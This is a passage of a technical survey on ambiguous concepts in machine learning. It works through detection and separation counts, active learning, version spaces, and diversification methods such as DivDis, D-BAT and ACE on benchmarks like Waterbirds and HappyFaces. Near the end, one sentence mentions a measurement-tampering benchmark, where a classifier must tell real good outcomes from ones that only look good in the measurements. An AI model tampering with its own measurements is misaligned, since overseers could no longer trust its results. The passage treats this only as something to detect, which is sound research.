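Taylor and colleagues also discuss conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels. The set contains the true label at about a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, and an ambiguous input should often receive more than one label. The guarantee assumes that the order of the inputs carries no information. This assumption fails for the tank detector, whose training photographs contain no mismatches. The detector could meet its 95% target on those photographs by using brightness alone, then give a single wrong label to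 every mismatched photograph. Taylor and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate is too high for systems in which one mistake could be very harmful.

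## How many deployment inputs are needed to reveal and settle the ambiguity?

When training data leave a concept ambiguous, the missing information has to come from inputs on which the surviving concepts differ, and these may occur only in deployment. Three numbers describe how long it takes to notice the ambiguity and resolve it:

- The detection count is the number of deployment inputs that must arrive before one is contested.
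- The separation count is the number that must arrive before every two substantially different concepts disagree on at least one of them.
- The label count is the number of inputs a person has to label to find the right concept.

Detection and separation need no labels, because the learner only has to compare the answers of the surviving hypotheses. The calculations below assume that inputs are independent draws from the deployment distribution Q, that the right concept is in H, and that labels contain no errors.

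### The first contested input

Let q be the region mass under Q. Each deployment input misses the region of disagreement with probability 1 − q, so n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Setting this equal to δ shows that a contested input appears with probability at least 1 − δ after

n = ln(1/δ) / q

inputs. If 1% of deployment inputs are contested, about 300 are enough for 95% confidence. The average wait is 1/q, or 100 inputs. If only one input in 10,000 is contested, the figures are 30,000 and 10,000.

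We can also use the formula to bound q. If none of 10,000 deployment inputs is contested, we can be 95% confident that q is at most 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A system that handles a million inputs a day could still receive up to 300 contested ones daily. The bound also assumes that the inputs are independent, and 10,000 photographs from one sunny afternoon provide little evidence about cloudy days.

The hypothesis class affects the detection count only through q. A larger class can only increase q, so it can only make detection faster. But fast detection isn't always useful, because a single contested input may reflect only one small exception. The learner also has to check whether any two surviving hypotheses differ on many inputs.

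### Separating every pair of concepts

Suppose K concepts fit the training data, and every two of them differ on at least a fraction ε of deployment inputs. A given pair agrees on all of n inputs with probability at most e^(−εn). There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair remains unseparated is at most K(K − 1)/2 times as large. This is no more than δ after

n = (ln(K(K − 1)/2) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

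inputs. The table gives the results for 95% confidence.

| Number of concepts K | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 680 | 6,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,610 | 16,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,990 | 29,900 |

Going from ten concepts to a million multiplies the separation count by only about 4.4, while making disagreements between them ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. The count therefore depends much more on how often the concepts disagree in deployment than on how many there are.

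For an infinite class, the VC dimension d takes the place of ln K. We need a sample of inputs on which every two hypotheses at distance ε or more disagree at least once. Such a sample is called an ε-net for the sets on which pairs of hypotheses disagree. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random sample has this property if its size is of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the same order as the number of labelled examples passive learning needs in the realizable case, although the inputs here have to expose every pair of hypotheses that differ substantially from each other, not just every hypothesis that differs substantially from the target. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)ᵈ labellings of n inputs, so pairs of hypotheses produce at most (en/d)²ᵈ disagreement patterns. Squaring the bound doubles the term that contains d in the number of inputs needed, but doesn't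 change the order. With d = 4, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the usual proof gives about 25,000 inputs, though its constants are loose.

Once the sample separates all these pairs, labeling its inputs brings the version space's diameter under Q below ε. Any two hypotheses that fit all the labels agree on the whole sample, so they must be less than ε apart.

### Choosing among the survivors

*Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses an elimination procedure to choose among K candidates. The learner finds an input on which two candidates differ and requests its label, which eliminates at least one of them. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every input. If the right concept is among the K, this takes at most K − 1 labels.

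K − 1 yes-or-no answers can be far more than necessary, since log₂K are enough if each one halves the set of K candidates. For 1,000 concepts, the worst-case number of labels therefore lies between 10 and 999. It depends on whether inputs that divide the candidates evenly appear in deployment, which the splitting index measures.

For comparison, labelling the whole separating sample for the 1,000 concepts at ε = 1% would take 1,610 labels. Most of these would be redundant, because the unlabelled inputs already show where the concepts differ and a person only has to answer enough questions to choose between them.

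Some experimental evidence suggests that trained models can help find the informative inputs. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied tasks in which several behaviours fit the training data. For example, training a classifier on red squares and blue circles leaves the right answer for a blue square undefined. For models already trained on other data, labelling the inputs the model was least certain about reduced the number of labels needed by up to a factor of five. These inputs, such as objects against unusual backgrounds, tended to distinguish between the possible tasks. Models without this earlier training gained nothing from the method or did worse. A single model's uncertainty can therefore locate contested inputs in some cases, but only if the model already represents the features that distinguish the concepts.

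### Ten features that always match

Suppose each tank photograph has ten binary features, such as tank type, brightness, the angle of the shadows and the roll of film. In training, every photograph has either ten 1s and the label 1, or ten 0s and the label 0. Only two of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns appear in training.

First let H contain all Boolean functions of the ten features. The labels do not constrain the functions' values on the other 1,022 patterns, so all of these are contested. A label on one pattern does not help determine the label on any other, so each needs its own label.

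Now let H contain only the ten single-feature rules, each of which copies the value of one feature. All ten fit the training data. They disagree on every pattern that contains both a 1 and a 0, which gives the same 1,022 patterns as before. The two classes therefore have the same region of disagreement and, for any deployment distribution, the same detection count, but their label counts are very different.

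With single-feature rules, four labels are enough if deployment offers patterns that split the features evenly. A photograph in which five features are 1 and five are 0 leaves five rules, whatever its label. The second photograph leaves at most three, the third at most two, and the fourth leaves one. If all 1,024 patterns are equally common, the learner finds four suitable patterns after about nine inputs on average.

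Each contested photograph may instead have nine features that match and one that doesn't. If brightness is the exception, the photograph's label either confirms the brightness rule or eliminates only that rule. The learner needs nine labels in the worst case and, if each rule is equally likely to be right, 5.4 on average.

Unlabelled data cannot reduce this number. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* considers N hypotheses that each differ from a central hypothesis by more than ε, on sets of inputs that do not overlap. It proves that, for some target, any learner needs at least N labels, however many unlabelled inputs it has. Suppose we add to H the rule that follows the majority of the ten features. Each single-feature rule differs from the majority only when its own feature breaks, so the result applies with N = 10, and the worst case rises from nine labels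 to ten.

The waiting times follow from how often the features break. Suppose each of the ten breaks has probability 0.1%. Then 1% of deployment photographs are contested, and the first arrives after 100 photographs on average. Once a person has labelled it and ruled out that feature, the remaining nine rules agree on all breaks of the same kind, so only 0.9% of photographs are still contested. The wait for the next new break is 1,000/9, or about 111 photographs, and so on. The average wait for nine different breaks is

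1,000 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2) ≈ 1,930.

This is the worst case, in which the right feature is the last to break. If each feature is equally likely to be right, the learner finishes after 900 photographs on average. The learner needs about 3,300 photographs to be 95% confident of seeing at least nine of the ten breaks. Any two rules differ on 0.2% of inputs, so the general formula for separating K concepts gives 3,400, which is nearly exact in this example.

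The table compares the two classes. In the rows where features break one at a time, each feature breaks equally often in photographs where the others are all 1 and in photographs where the others are all 0. The waiting times are averages, and the label counts are for the worst case.

| Hypothesis class | Deployment patterns | First contested input | All the patterns needed | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
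| Single-feature rules | all equally common | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Single-feature rules | one break at a time | 100 | 1,900 | 9 |
| All Boolean functions | all equally common | 1 | 7,700 | 1,022 |
| All Boolean functions | one break at a time | 100 | 7,200 | 20 |

The last row needs only 20 labels because only 20 contested patterns ever occur. The other 1,002 remain contested, but this has no effect on deployment.

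For the same reason, the learner doesn't always have to separate all ten rules. If brightness and shadows also always change together in deployment, no photograph distinguishes the two rules, and either will do. If each feature changes without the other only once in a million photographs, the learner will wait an average of 500,000 photographs for one that separates the rules, and the wrong choice would cause about two errors per million. Waiting that long is worthwhile only if a single error could be very harmful.

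### Features with unknown cutoffs

Real features such as brightness take many values, so the learner has to find the cutoff as well as the feature. Black and colleagues study this problem for an arbitrary pool of n unlabelled inputs with d numerical features. Each rule labels an input 1 when one feature is above some cutoff.

A simple method is to take each feature in turn, sort the inputs by it, and run a binary search for the cutoff as though that feature were the right one. The elimination procedure then chooses among the resulting candidate rules, one per feature. With ten features and a million inputs, each search takes about 20 labels, and the elimination step brings the total to around 210.

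The method is wasteful because each label also provides information about the other nine features. Black and colleagues choose inputs that advance all the searches at once. With a fixed number of labels, their algorithm either rules out a feature or reduces the number of unsettled inputs by a constant factor. The total is of order

d + log n,

or about 30 in this example, leaving out the constants. No algorithm can do better than this order, because for some pools each feature can single out a different input. A separate version of the algorithm also tolerates a small share of wrong labels, at the cost of an extra factor of log d.

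The same result holds, with D in place of d, for halfspaces whose boundaries may face in only D known directions. For example, if a rule can add or subtract up to two of the ten features before applying its cutoff, there are 200 possible directions, and the label count rises from about 30 to about 220, again ignoring constants. If the direction is unrestricted, no bound of this kind exists, because the learner may need to label all n inputs when they lie on a circle.

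### Constructing inputs instead of waiting

In learning theory, a membership query is a request for the label of any input the learner chooses to construct. Someone who can photograph an American tank on a cloudy day can make such a query instead of waiting for that photograph to arrive. For the ten features with single-feature rules, four constructed photographs would settle the concept before deployment.

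Constructing inputs can reduce the number of labels needed as well as the waiting time. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare straight lines in the plane with intervals. If the learner can only request labels for inputs from a pool, both classes can require about 1/ε labels. With membership queries, which let the learner construct its own inputs, straight lines need about log(1/ε) labels, while intervals still need about 1/ε.

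Suppose the inputs lie on a circle and the target line cuts off a very short arc. A label on an input outside the arc reveals almost nothing about where the arc is. But the learner can construct points on a much larger circle with the same centre. The target line cuts this larger circle nearly in half, so a binary search quickly finds the two points where the line crosses it, and these determine the line. No similar method works for a very short interval, because inputs outside the interval don't help locate it.

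Black and colleagues note that constructed inputs may not have a sensible label, as with the blank images in the previous section's tank example. Wang and Dughmi point out that a learner using constructed inputs also needs a sample from the distribution on which it will be judged. Otherwise, all the deployment inputs could lie in a region where it has never requested a label.

Ordinary inputs can sometimes replace constructed ones. Dasgupta gives an example in three dimensions with halfspaces through the origin. Most inputs lie on a horizontal circle at height 1, and some targets cut off only a tiny arc of it. A small fraction τ of inputs lies on a second circle at height 0, which these targets cut exactly in half. A binary search on the second circle finds where the boundary crosses it, which shows the learner where to look on the first. The learner then needs only about log(1/ε) labels.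 But it needs on the order of 1/τ unlabelled inputs to see any from the second circle, or about a million if τ is one in a million. With far fewer unlabelled inputs, it still needs about 1/ε labels.

### When a pool can replace constructed inputs

Sharma asks when a large enough pool makes membership queries unnecessary for halfspaces through the origin. It is enough that, under the input distribution, every plane through the origin has probability zero and every open set of directions, or its mirror image, has positive probability. Sharma's result for distribution shift uses the same two conditions but splits them between two distributions. In both cases the number of labels needed is of the same order, within a factor of about log³d of the lower bound for uniformly distributed inputs in d dimensions. The same rate holds for halfspaces that need not pass through the origin, if the inputs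 can fall anywhere in the space and every plane has probability zero. Gaussian inputs satisfy these conditions.

The method imitates an algorithm that uses membership queries:

1. Draw a random sample large enough that any halfspace which labels it correctly has error at most ε.
2. Use other unlabelled inputs to find a margin so narrow that probably none of the sample lies within it of the target's boundary.
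3. Run the membership-query algorithm to determine the labels of the sample. Whenever it constructs an input, wait for a real one that points in almost the same direction, and request the label of that input instead. An input that points in almost the opposite direction also works if the learner reverses its label.
4. Return any halfspace that fits the labels of the sample.

A real input can have a different label from the constructed one only if the boundary passes between them. Sharma modifies the membership-query algorithm to tolerate wrong answers near the boundary.

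Both conditions are necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution. If whole sets of directions never occur, the learner may never receive a substitute. Sharma constructs a distribution of this kind in which any pool learner needs at least 500 labels in the worst case to reach an error of 0.025%, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, although eleven membership queries are enough. If a plane through the origin has positive probability, the target's boundary can coincide with it. An arbitrarily small tilt of the boundary then changes the labels of many inputs, so no fixed margin is narrow enough.

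The number of unlabelled inputs can be very large. Suppose the directions are uniform and the substitute has to be within 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) of the constructed input or its opposite. Finding one takes about 20,000 draws on average in three dimensions and about 4 × 10¹⁸ in ten. Other methods need only about d/ε unlabelled inputs for uniform directions, so Sharma's method is far from the best choice there, but its bound on labels holds for every distribution that meets the two conditions.

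No fixed budget of unlabelled inputs is enough for all those distributions. Sharma shows that in three or more dimensions, for any budget U fixed in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions forces the learner to use at least 1/(10ε) labels to reach error ε. Nearly all the probability in this distribution lies in small clusters, where each label gives information about only one possible target. The more useful inputs come from a separate component with probability 1/(100U). With a budget of a million inputs, this component has probability 10⁻⁸, so there is a 99% chance that the learner never sees an input from it. The learner then needs at least 100 labels to reach an error of 0.1%. A larger budget would be enough for this distribution, but the same construction gives another distribution for which the larger budget is too small.

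### A lower bound for Gaussian inputs

The hidden component might suggest that only contrived distributions need huge pools. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, show that the difficulty also arises for the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Their targets are halfspaces that put only a small fraction p of the inputs on one side. They prove that a learner with a pool of m inputs needs on the order of

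d / (p log m)

labels to bring its error below p/2, up to factors of log(1/p).

The learner needs many labels because inputs on the rare side are hard to find, and finding one helps little in finding the others. The first takes about 1/p labels. In many dimensions, random Gaussian inputs are almost at right angles to one another, so no other input in the pool points in nearly the same direction as the first. Finding the next one therefore takes about another 1/p labels. The average of the inputs found points clearly toward the rare side only once there are roughly d of them. A larger pool is more likely to contain inputs that point in similar directions, but the benefit grows only with the logarithm of m.

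For example, let d = 100 and p = 1%. If we ignore constants and factors of log(1/p), passive learning needs about 10,000 labels. A pool of a million unlabelled inputs lowers the bound to about 720, and a pool of a trillion lowers it to about 360. Lowering it to 100 would require a pool of about 10⁴³ inputs.

This is consistent with Sharma's result for Gaussian inputs, which does not limit the size of the pool. Sharma notes that the two results together imply that, on these problems, any learner that uses so few labels must inspect a number of unlabelled inputs roughly exponential in 1/ε.

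With membership queries, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs only about 1/p labels to find the rare side and then about d more, up to logarithmic factors. It also tolerates noisy labels. The 1/p term almost disappears if someone can supply a few random examples from the rare side, much as searching for a positive example helps with short intervals. For a rare concept in many dimensions, a few examples that a person finds or constructs can therefore help more than a very large pool.

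### What can be estimated before deployment

The separation count can be calculated without deployment data because it depends only on the number of concepts or the VC dimension, the smallest difference ε that matters, and the confidence level. The formula holds for any Q, so planners can use it to set the size of a trial before they know how the deployment inputs will differ from the training inputs. They do have to choose ε, and the formula gives no assurance about concepts that differ less often than that.

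The detection count depends on q, which cannot be estimated from the training inputs when the relevant features always match. Estimating q requires an unlabelled sample from Q and a way to test whether an input is contested. If q is 1%, a sample of 10,000 inputs estimates it with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in which the sample was collected. For example, a sample collected in summer may not include the snow that separates two concepts in winter.

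Once training ends, the learner can bound the label count between log₂K and K − 1, where K is the number of surviving concepts. An unlabelled deployment sample narrows this range, because the learner can compute the label each concept gives to each input and so simulate its questions for every possible target before asking a person. In the ten-feature example, the worst case would be nine labels if features break only one at a time in the sample, and four if the sample includes even splits. This calculation requires listing the concepts or searching them some other way, which is difficult for rich classes.

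The hardest number to estimate is how many unlabelled inputs will bring the label count close to its minimum. Hanneke and Yang leave this question open for their general bounds and expect the number to be "quite large indeed". For halfspaces under Sharma's two conditions, the learner will eventually find all the inputs it needs, but Sharma does not show that the average wait is finite.

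## How is the region found for neural networks and other practical classifiers?

Under the exact test, which CAL uses, an input x is contested if some classifier in H fits the training data with x labelled 1 and another fits it with x labelled 0. A classifier that already fits the training data gives x one of these labels, so each input needs only one new fit, with the other label.

Suppose the tank detector has learned to classify by brightness, so it labels a dark American tank 0. If we add a photograph of a dark American tank with the label 1, classifying by tank type still fits all the data, so the photograph is contested. If we add a bright American tank with the label 0, no function of brightness and tank type fits, because the training data already contain bright American tanks labeled 1.

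A successful test proves that H contests x, because it produces two hypotheses that fit every training label and differ on x. Anyone can check these hypotheses, however the search found them. A failed test proves that x is uncontested only if the search always finds a fitting hypothesis when H contains one. Linear programming guarantees this for linear classifiers, but gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, does not. It changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and it can get stuck at weights that get some labels wrong even though other weights would fit them all.

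### Cost, hardness and flexible networks

The test requires fitting a new model for every input. If a network takes an hour to train, testing 10,000 deployment inputs one after another takes more than a year. Better training methods cannot remove this difficulty in every case. In 1989 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of only three units is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every instance in a reasonable time.

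The test is also uninformative for a network that can fit any labels, since every unlabelled input is then contested. Cohn and colleagues warned in 1994 that, for a network with many hidden units, the region can cover the whole domain until the network has learned the concept well. The remaining error may be small, but it could be in so many places that asking only about contested inputs does not reduce the number of queries.

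One compromise is to freeze a trained network and vary only a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that takes the network's internal features as inputs. The test is then a linear program, and the answer is exact for this smaller class. Sharma's results on replacing constructed inputs with unlabelled pools extend to such probes in the realizable case, but not to networks whose features are still changing. But a probe with 1,000 features and only 500 training examples can usually fit any labels, so nearly every new input is contested. Freezing the features also excludes any concept that depends on information the network has discarded.

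### A most specific and a most general network

The approximation that needs the least computation uses a single network and treats an input as uncertain when the output is between 0.1 and 0.9. This can fail because the output measures the uncertainty of one set of weights, not the differences between all the sets that fit the data. Cohn and colleagues showed such a failure with a target concept made of two triangles in the plane. The initial random sample included no point from the right-hand triangle, so the trained network was confident that everything on that side was negative. Ten rounds of questions all focused on the left-hand triangle, and the network still missed the other one.

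Their alternative, the SG-network, approximates Mitchell's sets S and G with two networks. The most specific network fits the training data while labelling as few other inputs 1 as possible. To train it, Cohn and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on one training example.
2. Draw an unlabelled "background" input at random and label it 0, whatever its true label.
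3. Adjust the weights toward this label too, but scale the size of the step by 0.75 times the error on the training example.
4. Stop when the network fits all the training examples.

The scaling makes the background inputs matter less as the network fits the real labels better. A second network, trained with background inputs labelled 1, approximates the most general classifier. The learner then requests labels only for inputs on which the two networks disagree.

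In one experiment, the target was a threshold function of 25 numerical inputs. With randomly chosen examples, halving the error took about double the number of examples. With the SG-network choosing ten examples per round, the error halved about every 32 examples until it fell below 1.5%. The gain was much smaller when the task was to predict whether an electrical power system was secure. Training on 500 random examples and then 2,000 selected in a single round gave an error of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random examples.

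Comparing two networks, one most specific and one most general, can miss most of the region of disagreement. In the single-point class, each hypothesis labels at most one input 1. If 600 of 1,000 inputs are known to be labelled 0, the most specific hypothesis labels every input 0, and a most general one labels one of the remaining 400 inputs 1. These two hypotheses disagree only on that input, although the region contains all 400.

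The source of the background inputs also matters. In the tank example, all four surviving functions label half of the training photographs 1, so background photographs from the training distribution cannot make the two networks differ. If the background photographs come from deployment and all four patterns are equally common, AND labels a quarter of them 1, while OR labels three quarters 1. The two networks can then reveal the mismatched photographs by disagreeing on them. More recent methods also use unlabelled deployment inputs.

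### Committees and ensembles

A committee is a sample of hypotheses from the version space. If a share p of the version space gives an input the minority label, k random members all give it the same label with probability pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ. A committee of 16 detects the disagreement with probability 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. Committees are good at finding inputs that split the version space evenly, but they often miss inputs that only a small share of it labels differently.

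In practice, researchers usually build the ensemble by training a network several times from different random starting weights. The resulting networks are not random draws from the version space, because gradient descent tends to find functions that rely on the simplest predictive feature. This is called simplicity bias. If nearly every training run learns to classify by brightness, the ensemble will rarely include a member that classifies by tank type, no matter how many such functions the network could express.

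*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) reports a related failure on a small problem with three input features, where the training data did not determine which feature to use. Independently trained models all used about the same mixture of the three, so their agreement did not show that the labels ruled out the alternatives.

Random forests can miss a pattern by chance because they build each decision tree from a random selection of the data and features. *REALITrees* (2026) tests active learning on data with 20 binary features, where the main pattern gives the label 1 when exactly one of two particular features is 1. Neither feature is useful without the other, and many trees in a random forest miss the pattern. *REALITrees* instead searches exhaustively for all the small trees whose error is close to the lowest possible. This search doesn't miss trees by chance, but it is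 practical only for simple classes of models. Raising the error limit to cope with noisy labels also admits a rapidly growing number of trees that merely fit the noise.

### Importance weights instead of a version space

In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) avoid keeping a version space for three reasons. Maintaining one appears intractable for neural networks and decision trees. A single mistake can permanently exclude the best hypothesis. Labels collected only from a region of disagreement are a biased sample, which may be of little use if someone later switches to another class of classifiers.

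Their algorithm replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much worse the fit becomes when x receives the opposite label. For each new input x, it works as follows:

1. Find the hypothesis with the lowest error on the labels so far.
2. Find the hypothesis with the lowest error among those that give x the opposite label.
3. Calculate the gap G between the two errors.
4. Request the label of x with a probability that is 1 when G is close to zero and smaller when G is larger.
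5. If the label arrives, give it a weight of one divided by that probability.

If the algorithm requests a label with probability 10%, for example, the label counts ten times. On average, the weights make up for the similar inputs whose labels it did not request, so the weighted error of any hypothesis is an unbiased estimate of its true error. The algorithm never discards a hypothesis, and later labels can correct an early mistake.

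In the tank example, a function that changes the label of a bright American tank is wrong on half of the training photographs, so G is about 1/2. When the number of photographs, k, is large, the probability of requesting such a label is roughly proportional to (log k)/k. It falls by a factor of about 67 as k rises from 10,000 to a million. For a mismatched photograph, whose label the training data don't determine, G is zero and the algorithm always requests the label.

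After n inputs, the error guarantee is about the same as for a passive learner with n labels. But when some hypothesis is exactly right, the bound on label requests grows roughly like θ√n, while CAL's grows like θ(log n)². Very flexible networks are still a problem, because if a network can change one label without affecting its fit to the others, G is zero for every new input and the algorithm requests every label.

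### Training classifiers to disagree

The methods above test one input at a time. Rejectron instead searches for a pair of classifiers that fit the training labels but disagree on many deployment inputs at once. Such a pair has a large distance under Q, which is better evidence of an ambiguous concept than a single contested input.

In 2022 Lee and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called DivDis. It uses one neural network with several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a classifier. Training minimizes

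Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L measures how badly head fᵢ fits the labelled training data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled deployment inputs, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. R keeps the share of inputs that each head labels 1 close to an expected value, since a head that gave every deployment input the same label would also have zero mutual information with the others. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms.

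Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over simple disagreement because a head that reversed another's answer on every deployment input would disagree with it completely while relying on the same feature. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between a head that has learned tank type and various second heads.

| Second head | Four patterns equally common | 10% of photographs mismatched |
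|---|---|---|
| Tank type | 1 | 1 |
| Tank type, reversed in deployment | 1 | 1 |
| AND or OR | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Brightness | 0 | 0.53 |

When all four patterns are equally common, brightness has the lowest possible score, so DivDis favours the pair of concepts that people would recognise. When only 10% of the photographs are mismatched, this pair still has a penalty of 0.53 bits. The penalty pushes the heads to disagree on matched photographs too, even though the two concepts agree on them.

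Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a set of bird photographs in which every training waterbird has a water background and every landbird a land background. The unlabelled deployment photographs also contained the other two combinations. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination it handled worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. DivDis chose between its heads using the labels of 16 deployment photographs on which the heads disagreed most. In a separate comparison, DivDis with four such labels did better than two other methods with 128.

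The same experiment illustrates why failing to find a second classifier does not prove that none exists. Someone who had trained only the ordinary ensemble might have concluded that the labels determined the concept, even though a very different classifier also fit the labels.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which trains one classifier in the usual way and then a second that has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first in deployment. If the two classifiers give an unlabelled input the label 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the second one's penalty is

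−ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂).

The penalty is 1.71 when both probabilities are 90%, and 0.20 when the second is 10% instead. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train both classifiers together, but the training was unstable.

If the right concept fits the training labels, the first classifier's error in deployment is at most its largest distance from any other classifier that fits them. D-BAT is based on this upper limit and searches for the most distant classifier. Unlike the Ben-David divergence, the limit depends only on hypotheses that fit the training labels. But gradient descent may stop at a closer classifier, and the distance it finds is then too small to serve as a limit. A very flexible network that can tell deployment inputs from training inputs can also copy the first classifier on the training inputs and reverse it on the deployment inputs. The distance is then 100%, so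 the limit is valid but too loose to be useful.

### HappyFaces and the mix rate

Aligned AI, a company that works on extending concepts to new situations, created the HappyFaces benchmark to test whether a method can find two concepts that both fit the labels. Each image shows a smiling or non-smiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled images include all four combinations, and the method has to produce one classifier for the word and another for the expression.

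The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the expression conflict. For these two concepts, it is the region mass under Q. The benchmark has two scores:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right on more than 90% of test images
- the average accuracy for mix rates from 0% to 30%

The test images contain equal numbers of all four combinations, so a method can average 75% accuracy by learning only one of the two features. Two copies of a classifier that detects only the word, for instance, would score 100% on the word and 50% on the expression. Aligned AI, which designed the benchmark, reported that its own method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over the whole range. It had not yet published the method when it reported these figures.

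One reader objected that the task is really clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled images to identify the two matched groups, and build the classifiers by labelling each of the other two groups "happy" or "sad". This would work if the groups were easy to separate. But those two groups can be labelled in four ways, which correspond to the four functions in the tank table, and the benchmark gives credit for only two. A method that must cover every way the concept might extend needs more than two classifiers.

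Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of Aligned AI also recreated the tank parable in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days, and it separated the two groups perfectly by brightness. It failed on unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks did not always go together. Their method used those pictures to find a second classifier that recognised tanks. The two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show a person how the classifiers differed. The paper gives no technical details or accuracy figures, so the example shows what the output might look like but not how reliable the method is.

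### Later work on the unlabelled inputs

In 2023 *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reported that methods such as DivDis and D-BAT are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that training models to disagree on such data also takes a lot of computation.

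In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% on six image and text datasets, each with two concepts that always matched in training. DivDis did best at 50%, where the concepts are typically independent, and D-BAT did best at 100%, where they always conflict. Each did worse as the rate moved away from its best value.

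Their own method, ACE, asks for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled inputs. The user sets a minimum mix rate, and ACE then repeats three steps:

1. For each unlabelled input, calculate how likely the two heads are to disagree.
2. Select the inputs with the highest values, in the proportion that the user has set.
3. Train the heads to give opposite labels to those inputs with more confidence.

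With a minimum of 10%, ACE selects only about ten inputs from a batch of 100, so the heads can continue to agree on matched inputs. This setting did better than every other method at a true mix rate of 10%, but its performance fell as the rate rose. A minimum of 50% gave the best results at rates of 50% and above and poor results at lower rates. ACE therefore still needs a reasonable estimate of how often the concepts conflict. Daniels and colleagues say the loss on held-out data can help provide one without deployment labels.

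Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a benchmark for measurement tampering, in which a classifier has to tell whether a good outcome is real or only appears so in the measurements. Without using the untrusted measurements, ACE performed about as well as existing methods. This is some evidence that the approach extends beyond artificial pairs of images, though they describe it as an early application.

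### Version spaces over reward functions

A version space can also contain descriptions of what a person wants. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies this idea to robots that learn from comparisons. Each hypothesis is a neural network used as a reward function, which scores a robot's behaviour. The input is a pair of recorded movements, and the label is the movement the person prefers. Each label eliminates the reward functions that rank the pair the other way.

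If the answers are correct, the bound on the number of questions has the same form as the one for CAL. This bound applies to the full version space, which is too large to search, so the method uses an ensemble of 16 reward networks. It starts the networks from different weights, optimizes them to satisfy all the answers so far, and replaces any that fail with slightly altered copies of the rest.

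The method queries a pair only if the ensemble is fairly evenly split. If n₊ networks rank one movement higher and n₋ rank the other higher, the score 4n₊n₋/16² has to exceed 0.75, so at least five of the 16 must be in the minority. If 10% of the surviving reward functions rank a pair the opposite way from the rest, a random sample of 16 would meet this condition only about 2% of the time. The rule chooses questions that eliminate many reward functions, but it can easily miss a less common interpretation of what the person wants.

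To tolerate wrong answers, the method keeps any reward function that agrees with enough of the answers in each batch, such as at least seven out of ten if up to 30% may be wrong. In a simulated walking task where the true reward function scored 473, the method scored 459 with no wrong answers and 417 when 30% were wrong. A standard method for learning from preferences scored 444 and 277. The answers came from a program that knew the true reward function, and the tolerance was set to the actual error rate. In another test with 20% wrong answers, setting the tolerance to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero greatly reduced performance.
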